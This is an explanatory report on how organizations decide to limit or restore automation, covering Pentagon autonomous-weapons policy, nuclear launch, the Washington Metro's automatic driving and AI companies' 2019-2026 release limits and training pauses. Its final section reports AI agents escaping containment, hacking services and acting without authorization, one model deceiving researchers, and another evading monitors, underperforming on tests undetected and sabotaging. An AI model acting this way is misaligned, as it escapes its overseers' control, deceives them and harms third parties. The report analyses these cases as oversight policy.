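The Pentagon has had a written policy on autonomous weapons for much longer. It issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive neither prohibits autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop, as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explains, though many people take it for a ban.

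The Department of Defense's revised directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul, They Need an Update*, American diplomats explained in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances.

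An autonomous weapon, one that picks its own targets once activated, normally needs approval twice. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must verify that the design allows for human judgment and keeps each attack within the time and area the commander intended. They must also see a testing plan and a preliminary legal review. Before the weapon enters service, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research, and the reviewers check the test results, the operators' training and a full legal review. A substantial change to the software or the intended targets can require a new review.

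Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this process. The most important exemption covers supervised systems that defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles against objects such as missiles when an attack is too fast or too large for people to handle alone. The directive excludes cyber weapons and mines entirely. Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that it also does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones.

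In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four reviewing officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The directive's general testing requirements still apply. But the deputy secretary also signed the 2023 revision, so the same office can grant exceptions to the rule and rewrite it. Human Rights Watch wants the Pentagon to limit waivers and make its reviews transparent. The Institute for Law & AI lists a provision on autonomous weapons waivers among the notable parts of Congress's 2026 defense act.

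The revision made few substantive changes. Breaking Defense (2023) reports that the text grew from 15 pages to 24, adding ethical principles, a flowchart and a working group to guide officials through the review, but no major new limits. The revision's definition of failure leaves room for some risk, explaining that minimizing failures does not mean reducing risk as far as possible "by never engaging targets".

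The June 2026 memorandum ordered another update by early September, followed by annual reviews, so the 2023 text may no longer apply. The Senate committee's bill would write the review process into law and create a database of failures and near misses. The bill would rely on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that the weapons work, although the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

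### How much the directive restrains

The Pentagon allows some weapons less autonomy than they are capable of. According to Just Security, Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but in 2023 the company's chief executive said an operator still had to approve each attack. This is a mode restriction like the ones on Patriot. According to the same article, there are no reports that the US military has authorized an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but there is also no official statement that it hasn't.

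The directive may explain some of this caution, but unreliable technology and commanders' own reluctance would produce the same result. Demand for autonomy is also growing. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, the bill behind much of the Senate committee's text, would make it policy to "maximize uses of autonomy" as far as practicable, under rigorous human oversight. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30, 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command to fuse and enhance military drone ops*). Under the memorandum, agencies must also drop contractors that repeatedly obstruct its policies, a requirement widely seen as a response to Anthropic's refusal to allow its models in fully autonomous weapons.

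### Why the nuclear limit is stronger

A leader who automated nuclear launch would be among the likely victims of a mistake, because the other side would probably retaliate against the capital. That leader would also be handing a machine the most important decision a government can make. When an autonomous drone picks the wrong target, the people killed are usually far from the person who approved the weapon. The limits on Patriot fit this pattern of restraint by those exposed to the risk, since the service that kept the limits in place was the one whose pilots had been in danger.

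Speed is also less important for nuclear launch than for some autonomous weapons. A country whose submarines can survive an attack and retaliate hours later gains little by launching a minute sooner. But a ship facing dozens of missiles may sink while its crew approves each shot, and a drone whose radio link is jammed may be useless unless it can choose a target by itself.

Only nine states have nuclear weapons, so an understanding between two leaders can cover much of the problem. Many more states and companies can build autonomous weapons. Israel's Harpy drone could find and attack radars by itself in the early 1990s, and Ukrainian intelligence says that since February 2025 Russia has used a drone that selects its own targets. An American commander can therefore argue that restraint gives an enemy the advantage. But a nuclear promise is not easy to check, even with so few states involved.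 Perimeter was in service for about eight years before Blair described it publicly, and Russia, which says the system still exists, has not joined the American, British and French pledges.

Written rules explain less of the difference than these incentives do. Directive 3000.09 has survived under three presidents, but it has been easy to keep because it lets the Pentagon build almost anything after a review. Human control of nuclear launch lasted much longer without a public rule. A rule would matter most if the incentives changed, such as if a rival learned to track submarines and speed became valuable again.

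The American refusal has also required little sacrifice so far. In 2019 two defense scholars, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued that shrinking warning times might require an American Dead Hand, but the military did not take up the idea. The refusal has therefore never been tested by the kind of demand that led the brokers to break their pledges, so its long record is weaker evidence than it looks.

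Pressure to automate is more likely to build in the steps before the launch decision. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* expects AI to arrive first in early-warning sensors and tools that advise decision-makers, and names automation bias among the dangers. A president with a few minutes to decide would have little chance to question such a system's conclusion the way Petrov did. The 2022 review's promise applied to these earlier steps because it covered "informing" the decision. The Senate committee's ban covers the decision to launch but leaves out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's separate proposal to forbid using AI to choose nuclear targets.

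## Deciding when to restore automation: the Washington Metro and other railways

Unlike a promise never to let a machine launch nuclear weapons, a railway's decision to switch off automatic driving after an accident is usually meant to be temporary, so someone has to decide when the system is ready to be switched on again. The Washington Metro took 15 and a half years to restore automatic driving after its 2009 crash, while a driverless line in Yokohama, Japan, took three months after an accident in 2019.

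The Yokohama operator stopped using the function that had failed and could restore it once engineers had repaired it. The Metro stopped using automatic driving because of a fault in a different system, although automatic driving itself had worked as designed. Repairing that fault did not settle when automatic driving should return.

### Driving a train and keeping trains apart

On the Metro, *automatic train operation* accelerates the train, holds its speed and stops it at the platform. *Automatic train protection* keeps trains apart by setting a speed limit for each one. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, explains in *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) that this protection works the same way whether a computer or a person is driving. An operator in manual mode controls the throttle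 and brakes, but the system brakes the train if it exceeds its limit.

To set these limits, the protection system has to locate the trains. The track consists of electrically separate sections, and equipment sends a signal through the rails from one end of each section to the other. If the signal arrives, the system treats the section as empty. A train's wheels short-circuit the rails and block the signal, so the system treats the section as occupied and lowers the limit for trains behind, to zero if necessary.

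Many faults in this design are harmless. A broken cable blocks the signal just as a train does, so an empty section looks occupied and trains are delayed. The dangerous fault lets a signal reach the receiver while a train is in the section.

### How a train became invisible

On the night of June 16, 2009, a Metro crew began replacing part of a track circuit near Fort Totten station. Technicians then had to raise the transmitter's power from 30% to 55% to make the circuit work. At the higher power, a stray signal leaked through the equipment rack to the receiver, which responded as if the signal had come through the rails. For the next five days, the circuit missed almost every train.

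Most trains got through safely. A train that the system cannot detect receives no speed command, so it brakes, but these trains had enough momentum to coast into the next section, where the system detected them again. The control room's software flagged the faulty circuit, but it produced about 8,000 track-circuit alarms a week across the network and automatically cleared any that nobody responded to.

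On the afternoon of June 22, a train entered the section at about 25 miles per hour because of congestion ahead, and stopped entirely inside it. Its operator doubted that the automatic system would stop correctly at stations, and was driving by hand, against the rules. The train behind, which was in automatic mode, had also stopped. About 17 seconds later, the protection system sent it a speed command of 55 miles per hour because the track ahead appeared to be empty. Its operator applied the emergency brake, but it hit the first train at about 49 miles per hour, killing nine people, including the operator.

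The Metro had already had two near-collisions in 2005, when a track circuit near Rosslyn station failed in a similar way. Its engineers responded by developing a better test, in which technicians imitate a train's wheels in the middle of a section as well as at the end. The test would have revealed the fault at Fort Totten, but none of the technicians the NTSB interviewed knew about it.

### What manual driving could prevent

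The Metro has not blamed the crash on automatic driving, and the federal findings do not support doing so. An operator driving the second train by hand would have received the same speed limit of 55 miles per hour. Because the track curved, the stopped train came into full view only 470 feet away. The NTSB calculated that immediate emergency braking from there would still have led to a collision at 24 miles per hour, or at 44 after a three-second delay.

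Part of the stopped train was visible from about 1,180 feet. The NTSB's figures imply a stopping distance of roughly 600 feet, so an operator who braked within about seven seconds of first seeing it could probably have avoided the crash. But the operator would have had to realize that the train ahead was stationary and that the protection system had failed, on a line where trains often ran close together.

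Both operators at Rosslyn saw a stopped train in the tunnel and braked in time, one stopping about 50 feet short and the other about 20. They were supervising automatic driving, so a person can catch this kind of failure without driving by hand. Still, someone driving is probably more alert than someone only watching, and in 2009 the Metro did not know how many of its circuits could fail to detect a train. When it tested 96 of them that summer, 20 had a stray signal like the one at Fort Totten. Manual driving was a reasonable precaution until the Metro had dealt with those circuits.

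Other measures addressed the fault more directly. Near Fort Totten, the Metro introduced an *absolute block*, which keeps a train out of a stretch of track until staff confirm that the previous one has left. This works even if the track circuits fail, but it would be too slow for a whole busy network. The Metro also began checking its records twice a day for trains that the system had briefly failed to detect, and the NTSB told it to remove every circuit module of the vulnerable type.

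Manual driving has its own risks, because an operator can move a train when it should stay still. In October 2019, a Metro operator who may have been distracted by a phone moved a train without permission, causing a crash near Farragut West station. WTOP's *More delays for smoother rides on Metro* (2019) reports that all the Metro's systems appeared to be working properly. Under automatic control, the train would probably have stayed still until it received a speed command.

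### Why the rollback lasted so long

Replacing the vulnerable modules took years. By September 2014, the Metro was ready to try automatic driving on the Red Line, according to METRO Magazine's *D.C. Metro bringing back computer-driven trains 5 years after fatal crash* (2014). It planned to start with half a dozen trains a day outside rush hour and extend automatic driving to every train by March. The schedule slipped, and Mass Transit's *Metro to Return Red Line to ATO Operation* (2015) gives a new start date of April 13, 2015, for eight-car trains only, because shorter trains needed a software upgrade. The Metro expected the other lines to follow in late 2017.

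The 2015 return soon ended. In *Metro acknowledges smoother rides would be better, but don't expect them soon* (2017), WTOP reports that the Metro quietly stopped the test "due to more pressing concerns". It had plenty of them. In January 2015, smoke from an electrical fault had filled a train near L'Enfant Plaza station, killing a passenger, and from June 2016 the Metro spent a year closing stretches of track for urgent repairs. In late 2017 managers told the board that cable insulation on the Red Line was deteriorating, causing signal defects similar to the one behind the 2009 crash, according to WMATA's *SSD Minutes* (2017). (WMATA is the transit authority that runs the Metro.)

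By then the reasons for waiting had changed. In documents from about 2017, the Metro doubted that automatic driving was compatible with the upgrades and safety rules introduced since the crash. By 2019 another argument was that the system was too old to be worth reviving. An official of the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission (WMSC), the outside body that oversees the Metro's safety, told WTOP that automatic driving might not return for five to seven years, and that the Metro might scrap the system first. In a trial of automatic doors that summer, doors had closed unexpectedly.

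Each of these reasons was plausible, but none was why the Metro switched off automatic driving in 2009. The Metro had set no date for reviewing that decision and no condition for ending it, so a new concern could extend the rollback without anyone having to justify the whole of it. Manual driving was also less risky for managers themselves, because a crash in automatic mode would have looked like a repeat of 2009, while slower trips caused no scandal.

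Pressure to restore automatic driving grew after 2021. In 2022, an outside review by transit professionals concluded that it would make the system safer, according to WMATA's *Rail Operations and Safety Update*. That December, the Metro aimed to restore it on the Red Line by spring 2023 and on all lines by the end of that year (Washington Examiner, *Metro seeks to bring automatic operation back for Red Line*, 2022). It missed both targets. In tests, apparently in 2023, some trains received commands to exceed the intended speed and others ran through stations without slowing, according to a news report that davinp reposted on a rail forum in *Safety oversight group says Metro is not ready for automated train control*.

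The Metro had banned automatic mode but left its controls working in the cabs, and some operators used it anyway. WMSC's *Automatic Train Control Violations* (2024) describes an operator who used it several times in 2023, partly to rest their hands. On one trip the train failed to detect the signal for a station stop and overran the platform by one and a half cars. The operator had also been eating in the cab. The control room's display showed that the train was in automatic mode, but the controllers did not notice. In 2024 another operator ran an empty train through seven stations in automatic mode and said they had been curious.

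### The return, line by line

The WMSC approved automatic driving for the Red Line on December 9, 2024, and service began on December 15. The commission had the power to refuse approval, whereas the body overseeing the Metro in 2009 could not even compel the railway to follow its own safety rules.

Operators stayed in the cabs and remained responsible for passengers' safety. Less than four months after the return, the Metro had trained all 206 active Red Line operators. Operators must still drive in severe weather, during single-tracking, in rail yards, and at junctions with a failed signal, according to WMSC's *Red Signal Overrun Eastern Market Station* (2026). Rain on the second day limited automatic operation to the underground part of the Red Line, according to NBC Washington. Wet rails give the wheels less grip, which makes it harder for a computer to predict where a train will stop.

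Stopping in the right place was the main problem even in good weather. A *station overrun* happens when a train stops too far along the platform, or beyond it, and cannot open all its doors there. Under the Metro's rules it then continues to the next station. Lukert (2025), in *Even more automation could be coming to Metro*, reports about 220 overruns on the Red Line between mid-December and the start of April, compared with 144 on the entire system in all of 2023. The Metro's own monthly figures, from WMATA's *Automatic Train Operations Update* (2025), show a steep decline:

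| Period | Overruns in automatic mode, Red Line | Overruns in manual mode, whole system |
|---|---|---|
| December 15 to January 15 | 84 | 24 |
| January 16 to February 15 | 69 | 24 |
| February 16 to March 15 | 46 | 25 |
| March 16 to April 5 (three weeks) | 13 | 17 |

The long refusal to use automation probably made restoring it harder. The equipment that tells a train where to stop had gone largely unused for 15 years, and most operators had little or no experience with it. Many overruns happened because operators wrongly pressed a button that cancels a station stop, so the Metro began disabling the button. At Judiciary Square station, some trains misread the markers on the track, and engineers could not fully explain why.

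### The commission's objection and the Metro's reply

In early April 2025, the WMSC refused to let automatic driving spread to other lines. It explained at its public meeting that the Metro was on course for about 360 overruns a year in automatic mode, more than it had recorded in manual mode the year before (WMSC, 2025). An overrunning train could hit track workers or equipment, and passengers might be unable to use all the doors in an emergency. The commission noted that a similar number of overruns in 1996 had led federal investigators to call for a systematic study of the causes.

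WMATA replied two days later that overruns were falling quickly and that 99.97% of automatic stops had been accurate, close to the 99.98% at two other transit agencies. It argued that those agencies did not count overruns as safety events, and that track workers had the same protections under automatic and manual driving. No Red Line train had passed a red signal since automatic driving returned, while three had done so on lines with manual driving. Passing a red signal is usually far more dangerous than overrunning a platform because it can lead to a collision.

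The 99.97% figure means that automatic trains overran about once in 3,200 stops. Manual trains overran about once in 40,000, based on the Metro's roughly 1.15 million stops a month. On these figures, automatic trains were about 12 times as likely to overrun during the whole period, and still about four times as likely in the last three weeks. A test of equivalent safety, like the one EASA applied to cockpits, would compare automatic trains with the manual driving they were replacing, and by that test the commission was right to object.

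The Metro's evidence on red signals was weaker than its argument. The Red Line has 27 of the system's 98 stations, so at the other lines' rate it would probably have had about one red-signal overrun in that time, and having none could easily be luck. The argument is sound, because an automatic train does not move without a speed command, whereas an operator in manual mode can move a train slowly forward without one. But operators can leave automatic mode. On March 28, a Red Line operator switched to manual without permission and moved a train without speed commands, according to WMSC's *Improper Vehicle Movement events presented at the March 17 2026 Meeting* (2026).

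The two sides had not agreed beforehand how many overruns would be acceptable, or how many would be worth tolerating to prevent one red-signal overrun. They had to argue about it after the results were in, when the Metro was already planning to start on the Green Line within days.

### Approval and later results

The WMSC approved automatic service on the Green and Yellow lines on May 20, after the Metro showed it had taken the agreed steps to reduce overruns. WMSC's *Red Signal Overrun Events Presented at May 13 2025 Public Meeting* (2025) lists what the commission wanted, including a standard process for reviewing overruns and a schedule with performance milestones. Automatic service began on both lines on May 23.

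The Green and Yellow lines had 25 overruns in their first ten days of automated operation, compared with 40 in the Red Line's first ten days, according to WTOP's *Metro's early tests of automated trains are positive* (2025). That was still a much higher rate than the whole system's in 2023. The commission nevertheless approved automation on the Blue, Orange and Silver lines on June 12. Engineers were still looking for the cause of some overruns, and Trains' *DC Metrorail still seeking cause of automated operation overruns* reports that the Metro expected to need another three to six months of work and testing.

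The decision was defensible because most overruns cause only inconvenience, and overruns on the Red Line had fallen by 70% since the launch. But the commission accepted a downward trend and a process for managing the problem in place of a complete explanation.

Red-signal overruns fell from 14 in 2024 to 11 in 2025, according to WMSC's *Red Signal Overrun at West Falls Church Yard* (2026). The drop is too small to credit to automatic driving, which covered the whole network for only about half of 2025. The totals also include overruns in rail yards and by maintenance vehicles, where the Metro does not use automatic driving. Another train passed a red signal near West Falls Church in February 2026. In response, the commission inspected how the Metro handles trains whose protection system has been cut out, according to WMSC's *Automatic Train Protection ATP Cut Out Inspection* (2026). Train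 protection, which failed in 2009, still matters more for preventing collisions than whether a person or a computer drives the train.

### BART after 1972

The Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART) opened around San Francisco in September 1972 with trains that drove themselves under an attendant's supervision. On October 2, a train approaching the end of the line at Fremont sped up instead of slowing. It ran off the end of the track into a sandbank, injuring several people. A faulty crystal in the train's electronics had made it misread the speed command.

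BART could correct that circuit, but California's regulators were more broadly concerned that the track equipment sometimes failed to detect trains, as tests had shown, the fault that later caused the Washington crash. BART therefore kept trains much farther apart than its designers had intended. Station staff telephoned each other to confirm that the line ahead was clear before letting a train leave.

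This restriction was better targeted than Washington's because it replaced the function in doubt, keeping trains apart, and let the computers continue driving. BART could then relax it in stages. A computer took over the checks from the station staff, trains began running under San Francisco Bay in September 1974, and BART reduced the spacing between trains over the following years.

BART also added logic that kept a section marked as occupied until the system had detected the train farther along the line, so the system could no longer lose a train just because one circuit had missed it. The Washington Metro's protection system lacked this logic in 2009. The NTSB notes that the system calculated speed commands without considering where trains had been a moment earlier.

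### Yokohama after 2019

On the evening of June 1, 2019, a driverless train on Yokohama's Kanazawa Seaside Line set off in the wrong direction from the Shin-Sugita terminus. With nobody on board able to stop it, the train traveled about 25 meters and hit the buffers, injuring more than a dozen people.

Investigators found a broken wire in the circuit that controlled the motors' direction. The train's control equipment had registered the change of direction at the terminus, but the command never reached the motors, which kept their previous setting. A more serious weakness than the broken wire was the design, which allowed a train to start when the motors had received no valid direction.

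The operator closed the line for a little over two days and reopened it on June 4 with drivers in control. It corrected the wiring and changed the trains so that they would not move if they lost the direction signal. Driverless service resumed on August 31.

Yokohama's operator had advantages that the Metro lacked. Its line is about 11 kilometers long and has one type of train, and the fault was on board, where engineers could inspect it. The operator also had a strong reason to hurry, because a line designed to run without drivers has few drivers to spare. The Metro already had an operator in every cab, so continuing to drive manually required no extra staff.

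### Writing the conditions for a return

A *restoration criterion* is a condition, stated in advance, under which an organization may switch automation on again. It should name the fault and the function the organization restricted because of it. The Metro could have announced in 2010 that automatic driving would return to each line once crews had replaced all the line's vulnerable modules and tested the new ones. According to the Metro's own account of the signal work, the Red Line would have met this condition around the spring of 2015. If managers had then wanted to wait because of smoke, old cables or cost, they would have had to say so and set a new condition.

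The organization then has to show that the repair worked, and a period without incidents is weak evidence. According to records, the Rosslyn circuit had been intermittently failing to detect trains since at least 1988, but the near-collisions did not happen until 2005. It is better to recreate the failure deliberately. Technicians can simulate a train in the middle of each track section, and engineers can disconnect a direction wire to confirm that the train will not move. Such tests also have to become routine, since the Metro had a suitable one before the 2009 crash but did not use it.

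Bringing automation back in stages limits the harm if something else is wrong. The Metro's 2014 plan to begin with a few off-peak trains was more cautious than its 2024 return, which started with a whole line, but starting with one line still kept the overrun problem from affecting the other five. Stages only help, though, if the results of one decide whether the next goes ahead. The Metro had scheduled its remaining lines by date, and the Green Line had to wait for better results only because the commission refused to let it go ahead.

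A railway should set numerical targets before the first stage. For overruns, the Metro could have promised to match the manual rate of about one in 40,000 stops. Showing that with 95% confidence would take about 120,000 automatic stops without an overrun, or roughly 20 days of Red Line service, and longer if a few occurred. Red-signal overruns are much rarer. At the rate on the manual lines in early 2025, the Red Line would need about 10 months without one to show that automatic driving was no worse. Collisions are too rare to measure this way, so the evidence on them has to come from deliberate tests of the protection system.

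A criterion for restoring automation also needs a person or body to judge whether the organization has met it, and a date for reconsidering the refusal if it has not. The organization need not restore automation on that date. The Metro might have had good reasons to keep its operators driving in 2015, but with a scheduled review it would have had to explain them while the repairs on the Red Line were still new.

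## Limits that AI companies have set on their own models, 2019 to 2026

Since 2019 AI companies have withheld finished models, paused the training of new ones and barred customers from certain uses. They often have to decide on a limit within weeks of learning what a new model can do, while rivals are building something similar. By contrast, the Washington Metro had run trains automatically for 33 years before it turned automatic operation off.

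Many of these limits target *misuse*, in which someone deliberately does harm with a model that works as intended. In 2026 companies also began limiting models because they had done things nobody asked for. This behavior is much more like the accidents that led to the refusals in medicine, aviation and rail.

### GPT-2 and Google's chatbot

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text-writing model, in February 2019 but published only the smallest version because it feared that people would use the larger ones for fake news, spam and impersonation. It published two larger versions in May and August and the full model in November.

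By the time OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in 2019, withholding it achieved little, because two graduate students had published their own copy in August, built with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI gave another reason for the release in *GPT-2: 1.5B Release* (2019), writing that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. That was weak evidence about how a more capable version would be used, and OpenAI had never said how much misuse would have made it stop. OpenAI gave up little by withholding the model, since it had no product to sell.

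Google had a capable chatbot, Meena, by January 2020 and a successor, LaMDA, in 2021, but let the public try only a restricted demonstration. It worried that a chatbot would state falsehoods or say something offensive under Google's name. Two of the engineers who worked on the chatbots left in 2021 and founded their own chatbot company.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. In December, Google's managers told staff that a company of Google's size had more reputation to lose than a startup, according to CNBC. But Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023. An advertisement for Bard contained a factual error, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Google opened Bard to the public on March 21, less than 16 weeks after ChatGPT's release.

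Google had therefore been right about the risk. It had held back for about three years, and nothing suggests that chatbots stopped making things up during those 16 weeks. Its situation changed because a competitor took the risk first and attracted millions of users. Google had not published any conditions for a release, so it did not have to explain which ones Bard had met.

### Claude Mythos Preview

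On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model much better than its predecessors at breaking into software, and said it would not release the model generally. Instead, it started a program called Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations access so that they could find and repair flaws in their own systems. Anthropic made the decision by itself, gave up sales to everyone else, and offered the participants up to $100 million in free use.

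Anthropic said it wanted to make models of this class widely available once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. This was a loose condition for release, since Anthropic set no figure for how often the safeguards had to work and would judge the result itself.

Nine weeks later, on June 9, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. The company lifted the limit on who could use the model but kept a limit on hacking, much as the FDA eventually let hospitals use Sedasys for some patients under some conditions.

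Skeptics could see other motives in the April decision. A model described as too dangerous to sell attracts publicity, and a large model is expensive to run, so Anthropic might have had to ration it anyway. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found that the model's ability to exploit flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. The safety reason therefore had a factual basis, though that doesn't rule out the other motives.

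Epoch's estimate also suggests that if one company is seven months ahead, withholding its model gives defenders about seven months to repair their software before attackers can get something similar elsewhere. In practice, defenders had less time. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that in early September OpenAI began releasing a model that it said surpassed Anthropic's best.

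### Pauses in training

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services (Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its own AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction, had taken unauthorized actions during security tests.

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. This made sense because a model can learn to earn the reward by cheating or doing harm, and both companies identified this stage as a source of the problem (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Limiting sales would not have addressed the problem, since none of these incidents involved a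 customer.

OpenAI paused training again in September, and in November Anthropic delayed the training of its next model.

| Company and date | What it paused | Published condition for resuming | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Stronger security and monitoring, with no pass mark | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | More evidence that models behave as intended, with no pass mark | Until August 28 |
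| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Manual review or better monitoring, for the parts still paused | Several weeks for most of it |
| OpenAI, September | Training of its latest models | Confidence in "additional safeguards" | No end date announced at the start |
| Anthropic, November | The first stage of training for its next model | Better security and alignment, with no pass mark | At least six weeks planned |

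OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company's account of its summer pause, mentions "great cost and delays to frontier research" without giving a sum. It reports that ongoing monitoring of a model's work for dangerous behavior adds roughly 20% to the computing power the work requires. Staff are expected to stop the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

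Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued, so the pause delayed future models without affecting current users. That makes it easier to sustain than the brokers' suspensions of index arbitrage in 1988, which lost them profit the same day. A lab that stops training for two weeks may not lose a customer for months, if at all.

OpenAI made the two-week pause public on August 18, after it had ended. TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026) notes that the company never said when the slowdown began or when the normal pace would return. It also raises the question of how much the decision was influenced by Senator Bernie Sanders, who warned on August 10 of Senate action against AI companies that did not pause. OpenAI had already halted risky research immediately after the July incident and announced limits on its next model on August 7, so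 the threat cannot have started the slowdown, though it may have affected what OpenAI said about it.

Anthropic's position was more awkward. On August 19 it was arguing that its safety guardrails prevented the kind of behavior that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Less than two weeks later it disclosed that it had paused some training itself. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) reports that the pause lasted several weeks after the July incidents, so it was probably still under way, or had only just ended, when Anthropic said it did not need one. Anthropic could argue that it had ruled out only a pause prompted by growing capabilities and that its own pause was a response to particular incidents, but few outsiders would have understood the August statement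 that way.

Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work, and product teams stopped developing new features. This was a commercial sacrifice, but Nolan reports that the move began in April, so the July incidents were not the original reason for it. Each reassigned team had to meet security exit criteria before returning to its old job. Neither company published comparable criteria for restarting its most advanced training.

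OpenAI's second pause suggests that the safeguards in place at the first restart were not enough. On September 20 an internal research model escaped from a restricted training environment, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI had restarted its largest training run under stricter security 23 days earlier. Days after the escape, the company disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites over the summer, and within hours it halted training of its latest models.

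In *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, Condon (2026) quotes the company's promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI added that it expected to pause again as new problems emerged. This was unusually candid, because it let outsiders know to expect short pauses instead of one long one. But outsiders can't check a condition that depends on the company's own confidence. OpenAI released a new flagship model less than eight weeks later, so either the pause had ended by then or most of that model's training had taken place before the pause.

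In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei announced on November 30 that Anthropic had delayed *pretraining* its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, by at least six weeks, to January. This delay differs in that no accident prompted it. Anthropic wanted to improve security and alignment (making models behave as their developers intend). Amodei also said Anthropic would hold back general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved.

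The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that a six-week delay in training would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The effect is small because smaller-scale research continues in the meantime, and much of it will still be useful when the large training run begins. The delay may nonetheless be valuable as time to repair security.

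### Clearing GPT-6 Astra for release

While OpenAI was dealing with the Hugging Face incident, it was also testing an unreleased model called Astra. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. OpenAI had first published its framework for such thresholds in December 2023.

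Having a threshold in advance made the result harder to ignore. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and delayed parts of the model's development and release. On September 3, less than four weeks after the announcement, it began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra. Semafor reports that businesses got it first, so they could fix their own security weaknesses, and that OpenAI limited the model's most advanced hacking abilities to a smaller group of testers.

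OpenAI had by then concluded that Astra was at the Critical level, but it could still release the model because it judged that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026), published two days before the release, reports results from a set of tests in which people try to trick a model into helping with attacks. Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other filters were in place behind this layer of protection.

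OpenAI also recreated the conditions of the July incident by giving each model very hard tasks and leaving nearby security systems as a tempting shortcut. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to get into those systems in 56% of the tests that simulated the original setting, while Astra never did.

This is strong evidence, like the track-circuit test that the Metro neglected. But unlike a track circuit, an advanced AI model can sometimes recognize a test, and may behave better in one than in ordinary work.

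OpenAI was relying on monitoring as a second layer of defense while its models were becoming harder to monitor. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's written reasoning, which the company's monitors read for signs of trouble, was less revealing than Sol's. When told to evade the monitors, Astra could underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got away with sabotage. OpenAI stressed that these results came mostly from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol.

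### GPT-6.1 Astra and its replacement

OpenAI planned to follow GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but at the end of September it decided not to. The decision came within days of the second training pause. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) describes the decision as part of a wider push to slow increasingly autonomous systems until safety measures catch up.

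*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026), which draws on a Wall Street Journal report, states that the model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond the tasks it was given. It was expected to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. Such failings matter most when a model works unsupervised, because the user depends on it to stay within its authority and report its actions accurately.

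This is the clearest refusal on safety grounds in the AI record so far. The model was nearly ready and OpenAI wanted to sell it, but the problem it cited was the model's own conduct. The company gave up the launch even though, as Nolan notes, it risked losing customers to a more capable rival. The refusal applied only to the model that had failed. On October 26, OpenAI published a safety report for a related model, GPT-6.1 Terra, in its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

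Independent scientists welcomed the decision but could not assess it. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford University said that OpenAI had not publicly explained what it meant by staying within scope and authorization. He called for independent oversight. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, but said the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

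OpenAI kept its limit on GPT-6.1 Astra but released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17, seven weeks after the cancellation. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports the company's claim that the new model beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost.

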